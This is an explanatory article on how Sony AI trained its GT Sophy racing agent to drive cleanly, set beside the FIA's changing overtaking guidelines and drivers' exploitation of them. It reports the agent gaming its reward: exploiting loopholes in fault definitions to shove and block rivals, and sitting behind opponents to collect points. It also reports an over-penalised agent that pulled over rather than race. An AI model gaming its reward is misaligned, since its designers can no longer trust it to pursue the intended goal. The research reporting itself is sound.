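# Teaching Competitive AI Agents Sportsmanship: The Case of Motor Racing

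## What is sportsmanship in racing, and why is it hard to teach a machine?

Sportsmanship in motor racing, or racing etiquette, is the set of written and unwritten norms for how drivers may treat rivals while trying to beat them. Drivers race within inches of each other, and some light contact is normal, but they may not ram rivals, force them off the track or block them unfairly. Stewards, the officials who review incidents, decide who was at fault and set the penalties.

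Since 2020 a team at Sony AI has been trying to teach these norms to Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a program that drives in Gran Turismo, Polyphony Digital's series of realistic PlayStation racing games. In October 2021 four copies of it beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo players by 104 points to 52. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe how they trained it and name four skills that a racer needs: car control, tactics, etiquette and strategy. They report that GT Sophy made notable advances in the first three but lacked "strategic savvy". It is now a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7, where it can drive well over 500 cars, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026). There, the company also ranks sportsmanship as the project's hardest problem.

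### One pass into one corner

Two cars are racing down a long straight toward a right-hand corner. The driver in front is the defender. The attacker is a few car lengths behind and wants to come out of the corner ahead.

The attacker begins by tucking in behind the defender. A fast-moving car leaves a wake, called the slipstream, where a following car meets less air resistance. The follower can build up extra speed there, then pull out and pass. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car*, Junior Johnson discovered the effect during practice and used it to help win the 1960 Daytona 500 in an under-powered Chevrolet.

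A defender who sees an attacker in the mirrors may try to block by placing the car where the attacker wants to go. Some blocking is legal. Formula 1's one-move rule lets a defender change direction once to protect a position, but a second change is an offence. Once the defender starts braking, they may not change direction at all, except to follow the normal path into the corner.

The two drivers are fighting over that normal path, called the racing line. The fastest way through most corners uses the whole width of the track, so two cars cannot both take it at once. A driver starts at the outside edge, cuts across to touch the inside edge at a point called the apex, and lets the car run back to the outside edge while leaving the corner.

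Suppose the defender stays on the left, on the racing line. The attacker goes right, to the inside, and brakes as late as possible. The inside path is shorter but tighter, so a driver who brakes too late there will slide wide into the other car. The attacker could have tried the outside instead, but that path is longer, and at the exit the attacker would depend on the defender to leave room.

As the defender turns in towards the apex, they can barely see the attacker for a moment. VSCDA's *Racing Room & Passing Guidelines* (2014), written for a vintage car racing club, explains that the lead car's mirrors swing to point outside the turn while its driver is looking at the apex. The club therefore expects the attacker to be at least door to door with the defender before the turn begins. An attacker who gets far enough alongside has earned racing room, a space on the track that the defender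 must leave free. How far is enough depends on the rulebook. The *H2R Challenge General Competition Rules* (2025), which cover club racing at the Harris Hill Road track, require the attacker's front wheel to be next to the other driver. They also require the attacker to pass safely and the defender not to block.

If all goes well, the cars take the corner side by side and the attacker leaves it ahead. But the defender may turn in as if the attacker weren't there, or the attacker may arrive too fast and hit the defender's door. The defender may also brake slightly early, before the attacker has pulled out of the slipstream, and get hit from behind. In each case the cars have touched, and a steward has to work out who caused the contact.

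### Measured rules, judged rules and conventions

Officials can detect violations of some racing rules with little more than a good camera, and track limits are the clearest example. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs Formula 1, defines them geometrically in its *2026 F1 Regulations Section B Sporting* (2026). A driver has left the track when no part of the car remains in contact with it. The white lines at the edge count as part of the track, but the kerbs do not.

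Such a rule is hard to enforce mostly because there are so many cases. At the 2023 Austrian Grand Prix, four people had to process around 1,200 possible breaches, according to TimesLIVE's *F1 trials AI to help tackle track limit breaches* (2023). The FIA then tried software that calculates how many pixels of a car have gone past the edge of the track. According to FIA figures in *How the FIA will use AI*, a Motorsport.com article about the 2026 season, the tool has cut the cases that need a human decision by 95%. A little judgement is still needed, because a driver may leave the track for a "justifiable reason", such as avoiding a crash, and somebody has to decide whether the reason was good. Gran Turismo uses a blunter test, in which a car is off course when three or more of its tyres are out of bounds, and the game notifies the agent automatically.

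Causing a collision is a different sort of offence, because stewards cannot decide it by measuring the contact alone. Under the FIA regulations, they impose no penalty unless a driver was clearly "wholly or predominantly to blame". The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Penalty Guidelines* (2026) set a baseline penalty of ten seconds for causing a collision in a race, or five in mitigating circumstances, but a light "kiss" between cars may bring no penalty.

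The FIA also publishes guidelines on who has earned room in a corner, to make the stewards' decisions more predictable. Drivers asked for them, and the first version appeared in 2022. But the current edition, *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026), begins with a notice that these are not regulations, followed by a warning that "many incidents require subjective judgement". It lists questions for the stewards to consider: what the drivers could reasonably see, know or anticipate, whether the move was "optimistic", how worn the tyres were, and whether the shape of the corner played a part.

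Racing experts still disagree on such questions. At the 2025 Brazilian Grand Prix, the stewards penalised Oscar Piastri, who had locked a front wheel on the inside of a corner and slid into another car. Many drivers thought the decision was wrong, according to The Race's *The five incidents FIA showed F1 drivers in key meeting*. They argued that the track's slope makes locked wheels likely, and that a locked wheel does not prove a driver has lost control.

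Some norms are unwritten. In Formula 1 qualifying, drivers slow down before a timed lap to open a gap to the car in front, and many of them think it wrong to jump the queue that forms. At the 2019 Chinese Grand Prix, Max Verstappen kept his place, lost his last chance at a lap when others drove past, and was furious. "It's not what you do in qualifying," he said, as quoted in Buxton and Barretto's *Does driver etiquette still have a place in F1?*. RaceFans reported that Lewis Hamilton answered "Nope" to the idea that this was an unwritten rule. Charles Leclerc thought such an agreement impossible because teams prepare their tyres differently. So the drivers did not agree that the norm existed. Two years later the race director, Michael Masi, left them to sort it out among themselves, according to Autosport's *F1 drivers need to sort gentleman's agreement themselves*.

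Formula 1 journalists Will Buxton and Lawrence Barretto disagree about the value of drivers' unwritten understandings. Buxton treats them as purely moral matters, settled "on a handshake" and separate from the regulated standards, and thinks a driver who hesitates over them has already lost. Barretto thinks they usually work in every driver's favour, though he accepts that drivers will drop them when a lap is at stake. Any punishment comes from other drivers. In qualifying at Singapore in 2025, Verstappen complained that Lando Norris had disturbed the air ahead of him on a fast lap. The stewards did not investigate, but Verstappen warned that "it will be remembered", as quoted in The Race's *The unwritten rule behind Verstappen-Norris hostility*.

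A convention can turn into a rule, usually after it has failed. Drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, could once keep racing to the finish line after officials showed a caution flag for a crash. Lawrence Journal-World's *NASCAR changes passing rule* reported that drivers often ignored a gentlemen's agreement not to overtake on the way. In September 2003, Dale Jarrett's wrecked car came to rest on the main straight in New Hampshire while the other cars came round at full speed. Within a week, NASCAR banned overtaking under the caution flag, according to Autosport's *NASCAR scraps yellow flag rule*. Formula 1 has partly replaced its convention for queueing in qualifying with rules. Since 2023, it has had rules against driving too slowly on the lap before a timed one, according to The Race's *The hidden F1 war that's become an 'insane' battleground*.

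### How an agent learns to drive

GT Sophy's engineers trained it with reinforcement learning instead of programming it with instructions for overtaking. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well.

Ten times a second, GT Sophy receives an observation, a list of numbers giving its speed, the load on each tyre, the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track, and the position and movement of nearby cars. The agent then outputs an action, which sets how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. The game computes the result, and a formula called the reward function scores the step, adding points for progress along the track and subtracting them for hitting a wall.

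The policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions, and in GT Sophy it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the total of future rewards. Braking reduces progress now, but it can increase that total by keeping the car on the road through the next corner.

The agent does not need a human driver to copy. Wurman and colleagues ran the game on 10 to 20 PlayStations, with the agent controlling up to 20 cars on each. Within a day or two, GT Sophy was faster than 95% of the human players in their comparison data. It then trained for at least nine more days, for a total of over 45,000 driving hours, to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times. Scientific American explained at the time that each trained version specialised in one type of car on one track.

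An agent learns to do what its reward formula rewards, whether or not its designers intended it. When the reward covered only progress, GT Sophy could learn to sit behind a fast opponent and collect points without risking a pass, so the team had to add a reward for gaining on other cars. Sportsmanship also has to be expressed as a number in the reward, which is hard when a rule depends on judgment rather than measurement. The game can detect that the agent has left the track or touched another car, but it has no signal for whose fault the contact was.

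### Too polite or too rough

The obvious first attempt is to subtract points for every collision. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that early agents were sometimes too cautious, braking when other cars were near and giving way when a rival came close. The penalty also applied to collisions that opponents caused, so the agents had reason to keep clear of every car. To show the effect, the team trained one agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round alone, which avoided collisions but was no way to win.

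So the team tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. That required a definition of fault, and every definition they wrote left loopholes that let an agent hit a rival without penalty. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public match, in July 2021, the latest agents raced some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers in a private test. The agents shoved cars out of the way and blocked aggressively. The feedback was that officials would disqualify such agents from the real event. The engineers changed the reward function to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for the worst kinds, and trained new agents in the week they had left.

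An agent might instead learn about fault from examples, as a trainee steward does. The team wanted to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on collisions that people had labelled with the car at fault, but did not have enough labelled collisions.

Better definitions would not have removed the trade-off between avoiding collisions and overtaking. A driver following closely cannot know exactly when the car ahead will brake. The only way to be sure of never hitting it is to hang back, and a driver who always hangs back never passes anyone. Racing well therefore means accepting some risk of contact, and sportsmanship is largely about how much of that risk a driver may fairly impose on others.

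### The contrast with chess and Go

Computers beat the best humans at chess and Go years before GT Sophy. In Go, they learned partly through self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play works well there because the rules are complete, so a program can check whether any move is legal without a referee, and because an opponent's mistake only helps the player.

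In racing, an opponent's mistake can get a driver penalised. Wurman and colleagues point out that this does not happen in zero-sum games such as Go and chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Their example from racing is a human who brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. If the agent behind has not allowed for that, it hits the human's car and the stewards penalise the agent, even though the human made the error, at least in the sense of driving less than perfectly.

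Self-play gives GT Sophy no practice with people who brake early, because its copies brake when it would. An agent that has raced only its copies can race cleanly against them and still hit human drivers. The team found self-play alone inadequate and gave the agent a mixed set of opponents, including the slower computer drivers that come with the game.

Racing also differs from Go in its scoring. A Go program can learn from wins and losses alone, but the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner drove fairly. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that developers of production-level agents typically still rely on human experts to make that judgment.

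## What do the written overtaking rules say, and how do drivers exploit them?

Sony AI's engineers found that every definition of fault they wrote left their agents a loophole. The FIA has had a similar problem with human drivers. In 2022 it began issuing written criteria for who has earned racing room in a corner, and drivers learned to meet them with moves the rule-writers had wanted to discourage. The drivers' behavior is in one way easier to interpret than the agents', because drivers will often say exactly what they were trying to do.

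### The current tests

The current edition of the FIA's Driving Standards Guidelines, dated 26 February 2026, centres on two tests of whether an attacking driver has earned room. Which test applies depends on whether the driver attacks on the inside or the outside.

An attacker on the inside must have their front axle at least level with the defender's mirror before and at the apex. They must have the car fully under control into the corner and must not have "dived in". The stewards must also judge that the attacker took a reasonable line and could finish the move within track limits.

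To earn the corner on the outside, an attacker must have their front axle ahead of the defender's at the apex, stay in control from entry to exit, and be able to make the corner within track limits. This is a much stiffer test than the one for inside passes, which is measured from the defender's mirrors. A Formula 1 car's mirrors sit beside the cockpit, well behind the front axle, so an attacker on the inside can earn the corner while still partly behind the defender. The FIA calls the outside pass "a more difficult manoeuvre to accomplish".

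An attacker who meets the relevant test has priority, and the defender must then avoid hitting them or forcing them off the track. In a chicane, where one corner follows another in the opposite direction, the stewards may apply the tests to each corner, but they usually give the first the most weight. On long curves with no clear apex, or with several, the stewards judge each case individually.

On the straight before the corner, the one-move rule limits the defender to a single change of direction. However, a defender who has moved off the racing line to protect the inside may move back towards it if they leave at least a car's width at the edge of the track on the approach to the corner. Swerving to shake a rival out of the slipstream may be acceptable if the rival is a safe distance behind. Once the defender brakes, they may not change direction.

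A driver who leaves the track may rejoin only when it is safe, and without keeping any "lasting advantage". The race director, who runs the race, may offer the driver a chance to hand back the whole advantage. If a defender cuts a corner and rejoins still in front, the stewards generally treat the position as a lasting advantage and expect the defender to give it up. The stewards alone decide whether the driver was "defending a position".

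### Guidelines and not regulations

The FIA copied the one-move rule and the rule about rejoining the track into this document from its binding regulations. The axle tests are not binding, so failing one, such as the mirror test, is not itself an offence. Stewards penalise offences in the regulations, such as causing a collision or gaining a lasting advantage off the track, and use the axle tests to help decide who was in the wrong.

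Garry Connelly, who chairs the Formula 1 stewards, said in an interview with the FIA (2025), when it first released the guidelines to the public, that they have "no regulatory value" and exist to help stewards reach fair and consistent decisions. Two incidents are rarely identical, and stewards also have telemetry (data from a car's sensors), radio messages and camera footage that the public never sees, so two moves that look alike on television may deserve different verdicts.

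In October 2024, Sky Sports' *Lando Norris* (2024) reported that the FIA planned to add the document in 2025 to the International Sporting Code, which governs all FIA motorsport. But the 2026 edition is still only guidance.

The FIA also tells stewards to look at how the whole incident unfolded. The 2026 edition suggests ten questions:

- How did the cars get there? Did someone brake late, dive in or move under braking?
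- Was the move late or "optimistic"?
- What could each driver reasonably see, know or anticipate?
- Could the driver have completed the move on the track?
- Did a car slide, or lock a wheel?
- Did anyone try to avoid a collision?
- Did either driver release the brakes to try to gain priority?
- Did someone place or handle their car in a way that contributed?
- Did the corner itself contribute, for instance through its slope or kerbs?
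- How did the cars' tyres compare in age and grip?

The questions about avoiding a collision and releasing the brakes are new. The other eight were already in the 2024 edition, and the worst problems began that year.

### From a "significant portion" to the front axle

Drivers asked for written guidance at a briefing late in 2021, which Connelly recalls was in Qatar. There had already been a long argument about that season's Brazilian Grand Prix, where Max Verstappen defended his place against Lewis Hamilton by running wide.

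The first edition, in 2022, was vague. According to Autosport's *F1's rules of conduct for drivers published by FIA*, an attacker had to have a "significant portion" of the car alongside. In judging this, the stewards would consider, among other things, whether an inside attacker's front tyres were alongside by the apex, or whether an outside attacker was ahead from the apex onwards.

The phrase "significant portion" in the FIA's earlier overtaking rules was too vague for a driver to apply while braking for a corner. By 2024 the FIA had replaced it with specific positions, which Autosport's *Why Norris was penalised* describes. A driver overtaking on the inside needed their front axle level with the other car's mirror by the apex, and then had to leave that car "a fair and acceptable width" on the way out. A driver overtaking on the outside needed their front axle level with the other car's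 front axle from the apex to the exit.

| Edition | Attacker on the inside | Attacker on the outside | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Significant portion" alongside | "Significant portion" alongside | Stewards weigh positions at the apex among other factors |
| 2024 | Front axle level with the mirror by the apex | Front axles level at the apex and to the exit | Inside attacker must leave room at the exit |
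| 2025 | Front axle level with the mirror before and at the apex | Front axle ahead at the apex | No "diving in"; inside attacker need not leave room at the exit |
| 2026 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | Four caveats, and a question about releasing the brakes |

Under the 2024 wording, whoever had their front axle ahead at the apex essentially "owned" the corner, according to *What are F1's driving guidelines and why is everyone talking about them*, a Motorsport.com explainer. An attacker could exploit this by diving in to get ahead by the apex, and a defender could do so by releasing the brakes.

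When two cars are slowing side by side for a corner, the driver on the inside can release the brakes sooner than the corner requires. That car then slows less than its rival, so its nose is in front at the apex, but it is going too fast for the tight inside path and will run wide afterwards. This would cost time if the driver were alone on the track. With a rival on the outside, however, the car running wide moves across the space the rival needs. The rival can back off, leave the track or accept a crash, and in any later dispute the inside driver can point out that they were ahead at the apex.

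In *How Austin exposed the flaws in F1's driving standards guidelines*, Oscar Piastri said that 10 or 20 centimetres could decide whether a driver had a right to space. A car doing 100 km/h covers 20 centimetres in about seven thousandths of a second. Piastri thought it very hard for stewards, most of whom have little experience driving racing cars, to judge this in the moment.

### Austin, October 2024

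The best-known case came on lap 52 of the United States Grand Prix in Austin, when Lando Norris was trying to take third place from Verstappen. On the run to Turn 12, Norris drew alongside on the outside. Verstappen braked later and was ahead at the apex. He then ran off the track with Norris beside him, and Norris rejoined in front.

The stewards penalised Norris because he was the overtaking car and "was not level with Car 1 at the apex", so he had lost the right to the corner. They found that by returning ahead, he had gained a lasting advantage off the track. They accepted that Verstappen, by driving so close, had left Norris "little alternative" but to leave the track once he was committed. For that reason they made the penalty smaller than usual, but they still applied the apex test against him.

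Jenson Button, a former world champion working for Sky Sports, objected to the test itself. He said Verstappen was in front at the apex only "because he's outbraked himself", and that a driver who knows his nose must be ahead "just lifts off [the brakes] and just lets the car fly into the corner". Andrea Stella, who runs Norris's team, McLaren, argued that Verstappen could not have believed he would make the corner. Anthony Davidson, another former driver on the Sky panel, defended the stewards. He thought they had been consistent all weekend and that a defender who is ahead at the apex can choose where to put the car. Verstappen had no sympathy for McLaren and said, "Outside the white line, you cannot pass."

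McLaren later asked for a review on the ground that Norris had already overtaken Verstappen by the braking zone. If so, Verstappen was the attacker at the corner, on the inside. The 2024 edition required an inside attacker to leave room at the exit and stay within track limits, and Verstappen had done neither. The same driving could therefore count against either driver, depending on who was the attacker. Stewards cannot use the axle tests to decide that, because they have to know who is attacking before they apply them.

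The stewards never ruled on the point because they rejected the request on procedural grounds (FIA, 2024). A review needs a significant new element that was unavailable at the time of the original ruling, and an alleged error in that ruling does not count as one. However, the stewards told the FIA that the review procedure seemed to suit decisions made after a hearing with everyone present, rather than those made "in the pressurised environment of a race session".

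Two other drivers were penalized at the same corner that weekend for forcing a rival wide. George Russell did it while passing Valtteri Bottas on the inside, and Piastri did much the same to Pierre Gasly in Saturday's sprint race. Piastri complained that his move was "basically a carbon copy" of Verstappen's, except that he had stayed on the track. The wording of the rules probably explains the different outcomes. Russell and Piastri were attacking, and an attacker on the inside had to leave the other car room at the exit. The stewards had classed Verstappen as a defender whose rival had failed the test for overtaking on the outside, so he did not have to leave room. Whether a driver was penalized for forcing a rival off from the inside therefore depended on which car had entered the corner ahead.

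Norris might even have done better by backing off and staying on the track. Verstappen had left the track while defending, and the 2024 text already included the clause about conceding a position, so the stewards could then have expected Verstappen to hand over third place. *How Austin exposed the flaws* raised this possibility and concluded that only the stewards could know.

### The 2025 rewrite

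Drivers and stewards met at the Qatar Grand Prix in late 2024 to fix the written overtaking rules. Noble (2025), in *Revealed*, describes two complaints. Drivers were lunging for the apex to be technically ahead and worrying about the consequences afterwards. Many also thought it too harsh that an attacker who had won the corner cleanly still had to leave room on the way out. Russell, a director of the drivers' association, said drivers believe that anyone who overtakes on the inside and can stay on the track has "the right" to run the other driver wide. He said it had been that way since go-karting.

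The FIA issued the result, version 4.1, on 20 February 2025. An attacker on the inside now had to be alongside the defender before the apex as well as at it, which ruled out arriving at the last moment. The ban on having "dived in" reinforced this requirement. The new version dropped the duty to leave room at the exit. It also required an attacker on the outside to be ahead of the defender, where previously drawing level had been enough.

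The first big test of the revised text came two months later, at the opening corner of the Saudi Arabian Grand Prix in Jeddah. Verstappen started from pole position, but Piastri made a better start and took the inside. Verstappen braked later on the outside and got his front axle slightly ahead further round the corner, according to The Race's *F1 stewards' logic for penalising Verstappen*. He then cut across the paved run-off beyond the edge of the track and rejoined in the lead.

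This time, late braking did not help Verstappen. The stewards found that Piastri's front axle had been alongside Verstappen's mirror before and at the apex, and "it was therefore Car 81's corner", according to the verdict quoted in *Explained*, a Crash.net article. They penalised Verstappen for keeping a lead that he should have given back. His team, Red Bull, produced an onboard photograph that it said showed him ahead at the apex, but Noble points out that this no longer mattered, since Piastri only had to be level with the mirror. Red Bull's team principal, Christian Horner, protested that "Max just can't disappear at this point in time". The verdict was a fair reading of the text. But Piastri had run to the edge of the track and left Verstappen no room, and Noble argues that under the 2024 wording Piastri might have been in trouble instead.

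Two weeks later, in Miami, Verstappen was on the inside. He had locked a wheel and run wide at the first corner, which let Norris get almost fully alongside him on the outside for the second. Hughes (2025), in *Miami showed Verstappen exploiting F1 rules to max*, studied the onboard footage and engine sound. Verstappen appears to have deliberately gone in too fast, reached the apex marginally ahead, and then come a long way off the throttle for most of the rest of the corner because he could not get round it otherwise. The cars banged front wheels, and he still ran over the kerb at the exit.

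Norris had a wall ahead of him, so he backed off and lost several places. He asked over the radio, "What am I meant to do, just drive into the wall or something?" The stewards judged that Norris had not been far enough alongside and took no action. Hughes suspects that under the old rules Verstappen would have gone in more slowly, run Norris wide anyway and blamed a slide. He calls the new choices facing both drivers unnatural, because "now, the race is to the apex".

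The rewritten rules made late dives by attackers riskier, but they also gave defenders on the inside more to gain from a similar trick. A rival on the outside now had to be ahead at the apex, and the defender could prevent that by easing off the brakes.

Drivers adjusted quickly. Later in the same Miami race, Verstappen kept to the inside on the straights so that Piastri and Norris would have to go round the outside, where the test was harder to pass. Noble (2025), in *'Not natural anymore'*, recounts that his race engineer told him to "make him work for it". Piastri eventually got past by switching back to the inside at the exit of a corner. Verstappen's tactic was not dishonest, and drivers have always protected the inside. But the guidelines had given defenders another reason to do it, even though this edition was meant to make overtaking easier.

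### "We always find a way to exploit"

By the summer of 2025, drivers were describing the technique openly. Alex Albon complained in The Race's *The tactic that's triggered fears of F1 becoming 'contact sport'* that rivals on the inside had released the brakes and pushed him off the track in Spain and again in Canada. He said this was "creating a contact sport" because it gave him a reason to accept a crash. If he avoided one, he lost the place or had to cut the corner, and in Spain he got a penalty for what followed. If he turned in, knowing that the other car would hit him, the other driver would get the penalty.

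Liam Lawson, who had used the tactic against Albon in Spain, agreed with him. In Albon's place he would be "totally pissed", he said, "because it's exactly what we're doing". Lawson said Fernando Alonso had done the same to him in Miami, knowing that if he released the brake and got his nose just ahead at the apex, Lawson would lose his right to room on the outside. They collided and Alonso ended up in the wall. Lawson did not think drivers would stop on their own. "As drivers we always find a way to exploit," he said, and "in a race, we're going to do what we have to."

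Lawson also said this had been less of a problem in karting, because a driver who hung on around the outside without having earned the corner ended up in the grass. Formula 1 tracks often have paved run-off, so the driver can go off, rejoin and argue about it. The risk of landing in the grass had deterred drivers without a written rule. Once paved run-off made mistakes easy to recover from, someone had to write down who was entitled to the corner, and drivers could study the wording.

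Oliver Bearman said that in the middle of a fight, a driver has to think, "what does point three of the guidelines say?"

### The 2025 review and the 2026 edition

The drivers and stewards met again in Qatar on 27 November 2025 and went through five cases. In one, from the Dutch Grand Prix at Zandvoort, Carlos Sainz and Lawson collided on a long curve and the stewards penalised Sainz. On review, they cancelled the penalty because Lawson had slid momentarily and caused the contact, but they still held that Sainz had not earned racing room. So a driver can fail the axle tests for racing room and still not be at fault for a collision.

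Another case was Piastri's disputed penalty in Brazil. The stewards ruled that he was not far enough alongside Kimi Antonelli and that his locked wheel showed the move was over-ambitious. According to *FIA reveals tweaks to F1 2026 driver guidelines after Qatar meeting* (2026), many drivers thought Antonelli had cut him off. Piastri argued that he could not "disappear" from the inside of the corner.

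According to the FIA (2025), those at the meeting agreed that guidelines cannot cover every scenario and that each stewards' panel therefore needs an experienced former driver. When stewards might not have all the evidence during the race, the drivers clearly preferred a hearing afterwards.

A ruling ten days later showed how much room for judgment the stewards already had. At the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, Norris again overtook a rival, Yuki Tsunoda, while off the track. The stewards took no action because they found that Tsunoda's own driving had caused it (FIA, 2025). In Austin the year before, Verstappen's driving had only reduced Norris's penalty. The facts differed, since Norris left the track on a straight in Abu Dhabi, but in both cases the stewards had to decide how far a rival's driving excused an illegal pass.

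The 2026 edition keeps the axle tests unchanged but adds caveats. One is that a car that is overtaking or being overtaken cannot simply "disappear". Horner made this argument for Verstappen in Jeddah, Piastri made it for himself in Brazil, and the FIA has now adopted it almost word for word. Another is that locking a wheel does not necessarily mean the driver has lost control, and may result from an attempt to avoid a collision or from the "laws of physics". It's hard to say how the stewards would decide Jeddah today, because Piastri would still pass the inside test but Verstappen could cite the guidelines in his defence.

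The apex can vary with the racing line and the shape of the corner. This may be the most far-reaching caveat, because every axle test measures position at the apex, or before it and at it. A test that looks exact to the centimetre therefore depends on a judgment about where to take the measurement.

The new question about the brakes covers the trick that Button described in Austin, and it applies to both attackers and defenders. Telemetry can show the stewards when a driver eased off the brake pedal, but not why. Drivers normally release the brakes gradually as they turn into a corner, so the stewards have to distinguish ordinary technique from an attempt to gain priority. The FIA has not banned the move, but the stewards can now count it against a driver.

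It is unclear whether the stewards will do so. The 2024 guidelines already included late braking and diving in among the questions to consider, but the Austin stewards still ruled that Norris had lost his right to the corner because of where his car was at the apex. *FIA reveals tweaks* notes that critics had often accused the stewards of applying the guidelines too rigidly. If that was the real fault, the old text already allowed the stewards to correct it, and in the 2026 edition the FIA mostly tells them to do so. The FIA announced that the stewards would exercise "more flexibility", as quoted in GPblog's *FIA announce new F1 driving and penalty guidelines for 2026 season* (2026).

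### Precise tests or good judges?

The simplest argument for precise tests is that drivers originally asked to know, before trying a move, how the stewards would judge it. Even Verstappen, who says he would rather leave racing "more natural", said after Miami that it was "quite clear what is allowed and what isn't allowed". Precise tests also protect stewards from suspicions of favouritism, which are harder to raise when a decision rests on the position of an axle. After Russell's penalty in Austin, his team principal at Mercedes, Toto Wolff, wondered aloud about "certain patterns in stewarding decisions".

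The FIA says data from three seasons show that the guidelines have made decisions more consistent. It published no figures with that statement, so outsiders cannot check how large the improvement was. Consistency also does not guarantee good decisions, because stewards who always reward the driver who releases the brakes are consistent too.

Written tests also have the practical advantage of working at different levels of racing. According to Jamaica Motorsports (2026), the FIA extended a set of driving guidelines in April 2026 to every category of circuit racing, from grassroots events to world championships. A club steward may have no telemetry and no former Formula 1 driver to consult, but can still use video to compare the position of one car's axle with the other car's mirror.

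People who favour discretion make two main arguments. Sainz said after Austin that no rule book could include every scenario. Horner said that with too many rules, "you end up driving to the regs". Horner's argument is the stronger one, and the events of 2024 and 2025 support it. Rule-writers can keep adding scenarios, but each exact threshold gives competitors something new to aim at. Discretion makes that harder because the stewards settle the exact limit only after the incident, but this also means that honest drivers can't know the limit in advance.

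Russell thinks the choice depends on who is judging. In the summer of 2025, he said that Formula 1 was using about 20 volunteer stewards over a season and that they all interpreted incidents slightly differently. A steward who works at one race in four needs detailed guidance. With a small, paid, permanent panel, drivers and stewards would learn each other's views, and the sport could perhaps cut back the guidelines and judge each incident "slightly more on how it happens".

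The FIA has since accepted part of this. It will begin recruiting full-time stewards for 2027 and build up a department of 12 to 15, according to Formula 1's *FIA to introduce full-time stewards in F1 from 2027* (19 November 2026). It is also keeping the guidelines for now.

A week later, the drivers and stewards held their annual meeting in Qatar. Noble (2026) reports in *F1 drivers just played Kahoot! on real stewards' decisions* that the FIA, as an experiment, showed the drivers real incidents from the season and had them vote on the right penalty in a quiz game on their phones, partly to get more honest answers than they would give aloud. The drivers and stewards agreed unanimously on some incidents but were more divided on others. Sony AI once hoped to train a classifier of fault on collisions labelled by people, and the divided opinion here suggests that even the best-qualified labellers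 would disagree about some of them.

By all accounts the two sides were closer together than at any earlier meeting, and nobody made a major call for change. Antonelli, the new world champion, said the guidelines "don't really need to change", but he wanted stewards to stop looking for a culprit every time. In some borderline incidents, he said, "it's so hard to establish who is at fault", and he would have the stewards call those racing incidents and penalise nobody.

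## How can a reward function discourage unsporting contact?

Stewards who cannot work out who caused a collision can call it a racing incident and penalise nobody. GT Sophy's engineers did not have that option, because a reward function must produce a number for every step of training, ten times a second. The agent never received a steward's ruling, so the engineers had to base the number for collisions on a flag indicating contact.

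The reward function for the October 2021 race therefore penalizes the agent for any contact, whoever caused it, and penalizes it more for a few kinds that are usually its fault.

### Points for progress and passing

Wurman and colleagues built the reward from eight components. After each step, the program calculates every component from the change in the game's state, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The engineers tuned the weights by hand for each of the three tracks: Seaside, Maggiore and Sarthe.

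The main component of the reward is progress, measured in metres along the centre line of the track since the last step. A car doing 180 km/h covers 5 metres per step, so it earns 5 points. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* gives cutting corners as an example of a loophole that the objectives had to close. The agent therefore earns no progress points while it is off course, and it also loses points equal to the seconds it has just spent off course times the square of its speed in km/h. At 200 km/h, it loses 4,000 points, before weighting, for a tenth of a second off course.

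Sarthe is so fast that squaring the speed would have produced enormous penalties. The team used the plain speed there, so the penalty for the same mistake is 20 points, and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes. A similar penalty applies to hitting walls. On the two slower tracks, another penalty discourages sliding the tyres, which makes a car harder to control.

These penalties do not necessarily slow the agent down. When the team removed the off-course penalty in time trials at Maggiore, the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%, and lap times increased.

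The passing bonus covers every rival up to 40 metres ahead of the agent or 20 metres behind it. The agent earns a point for each metre it gains relative to that rival and loses a point for each metre it gives up, so a complete pass, from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead, earns 60 points. This symmetry prevents the agent from accumulating points by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back, and it gives the agent a reason to defend its place. In four-against-four races, where a team score of 19.5 is a tie, agents trained with the bonus averaged 19.73 and agents trained without it averaged 14.88.

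The bonus also encourages contact, because it depends only on the metres gained. If the agent knocks a rival off the track, the rival falls back quickly and the agent earns the bonus sooner.

### The three contact penalties

Three components deal with contact between cars. Before weighting, they are:

- **Any-collision penalty:** −1 whenever the agent's car collides with at least one other car, and otherwise 0.
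- **Rear-end penalty:** −|v − vᵢ|² for each car i that the agent touches while that car is ahead, where v is the agent's velocity and vᵢ is the other car's. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Unsporting-collision penalty, at Sarthe only:** −1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a rival on a straight, or if it has any collision in a curve except one in which a rival hits it from behind. Otherwise it is 0.

The rear-end penalty can also apply to side-by-side contact, because "ahead" means further along the centre line, and a car alongside the agent with its nose slightly in front counts as ahead. The velocities include direction as well as speed, so two cars both doing 180 km/h on headings 10 degrees apart differ in velocity by about 8.7 metres per second, which gives a penalty of 76 points. Wurman and colleagues singled out bumps from behind because they were a common way to make a rival lose control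 and a common reason for stewards to penalise the agent.

In an earlier Gran Turismo project, *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Song, Lin and colleagues multiplied the collision penalty by the square of the agent's own speed. Brushing another car at 200 km/h therefore incurred the same penalty as ramming it at that speed. GT Sophy's rear-end penalty uses the difference between the two cars' velocities, which better indicates how hard they hit each other.

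The team added the unsporting-collision penalty because high speeds at the Sarthe track made collisions hard to avoid. They first tried increasing the penalty for all collisions there, but the agents became very timid. The extra penalty applies mostly when the agent is likely to be at fault, so it can be larger without discouraging the agent as much from driving near other cars.

### What a bump costs

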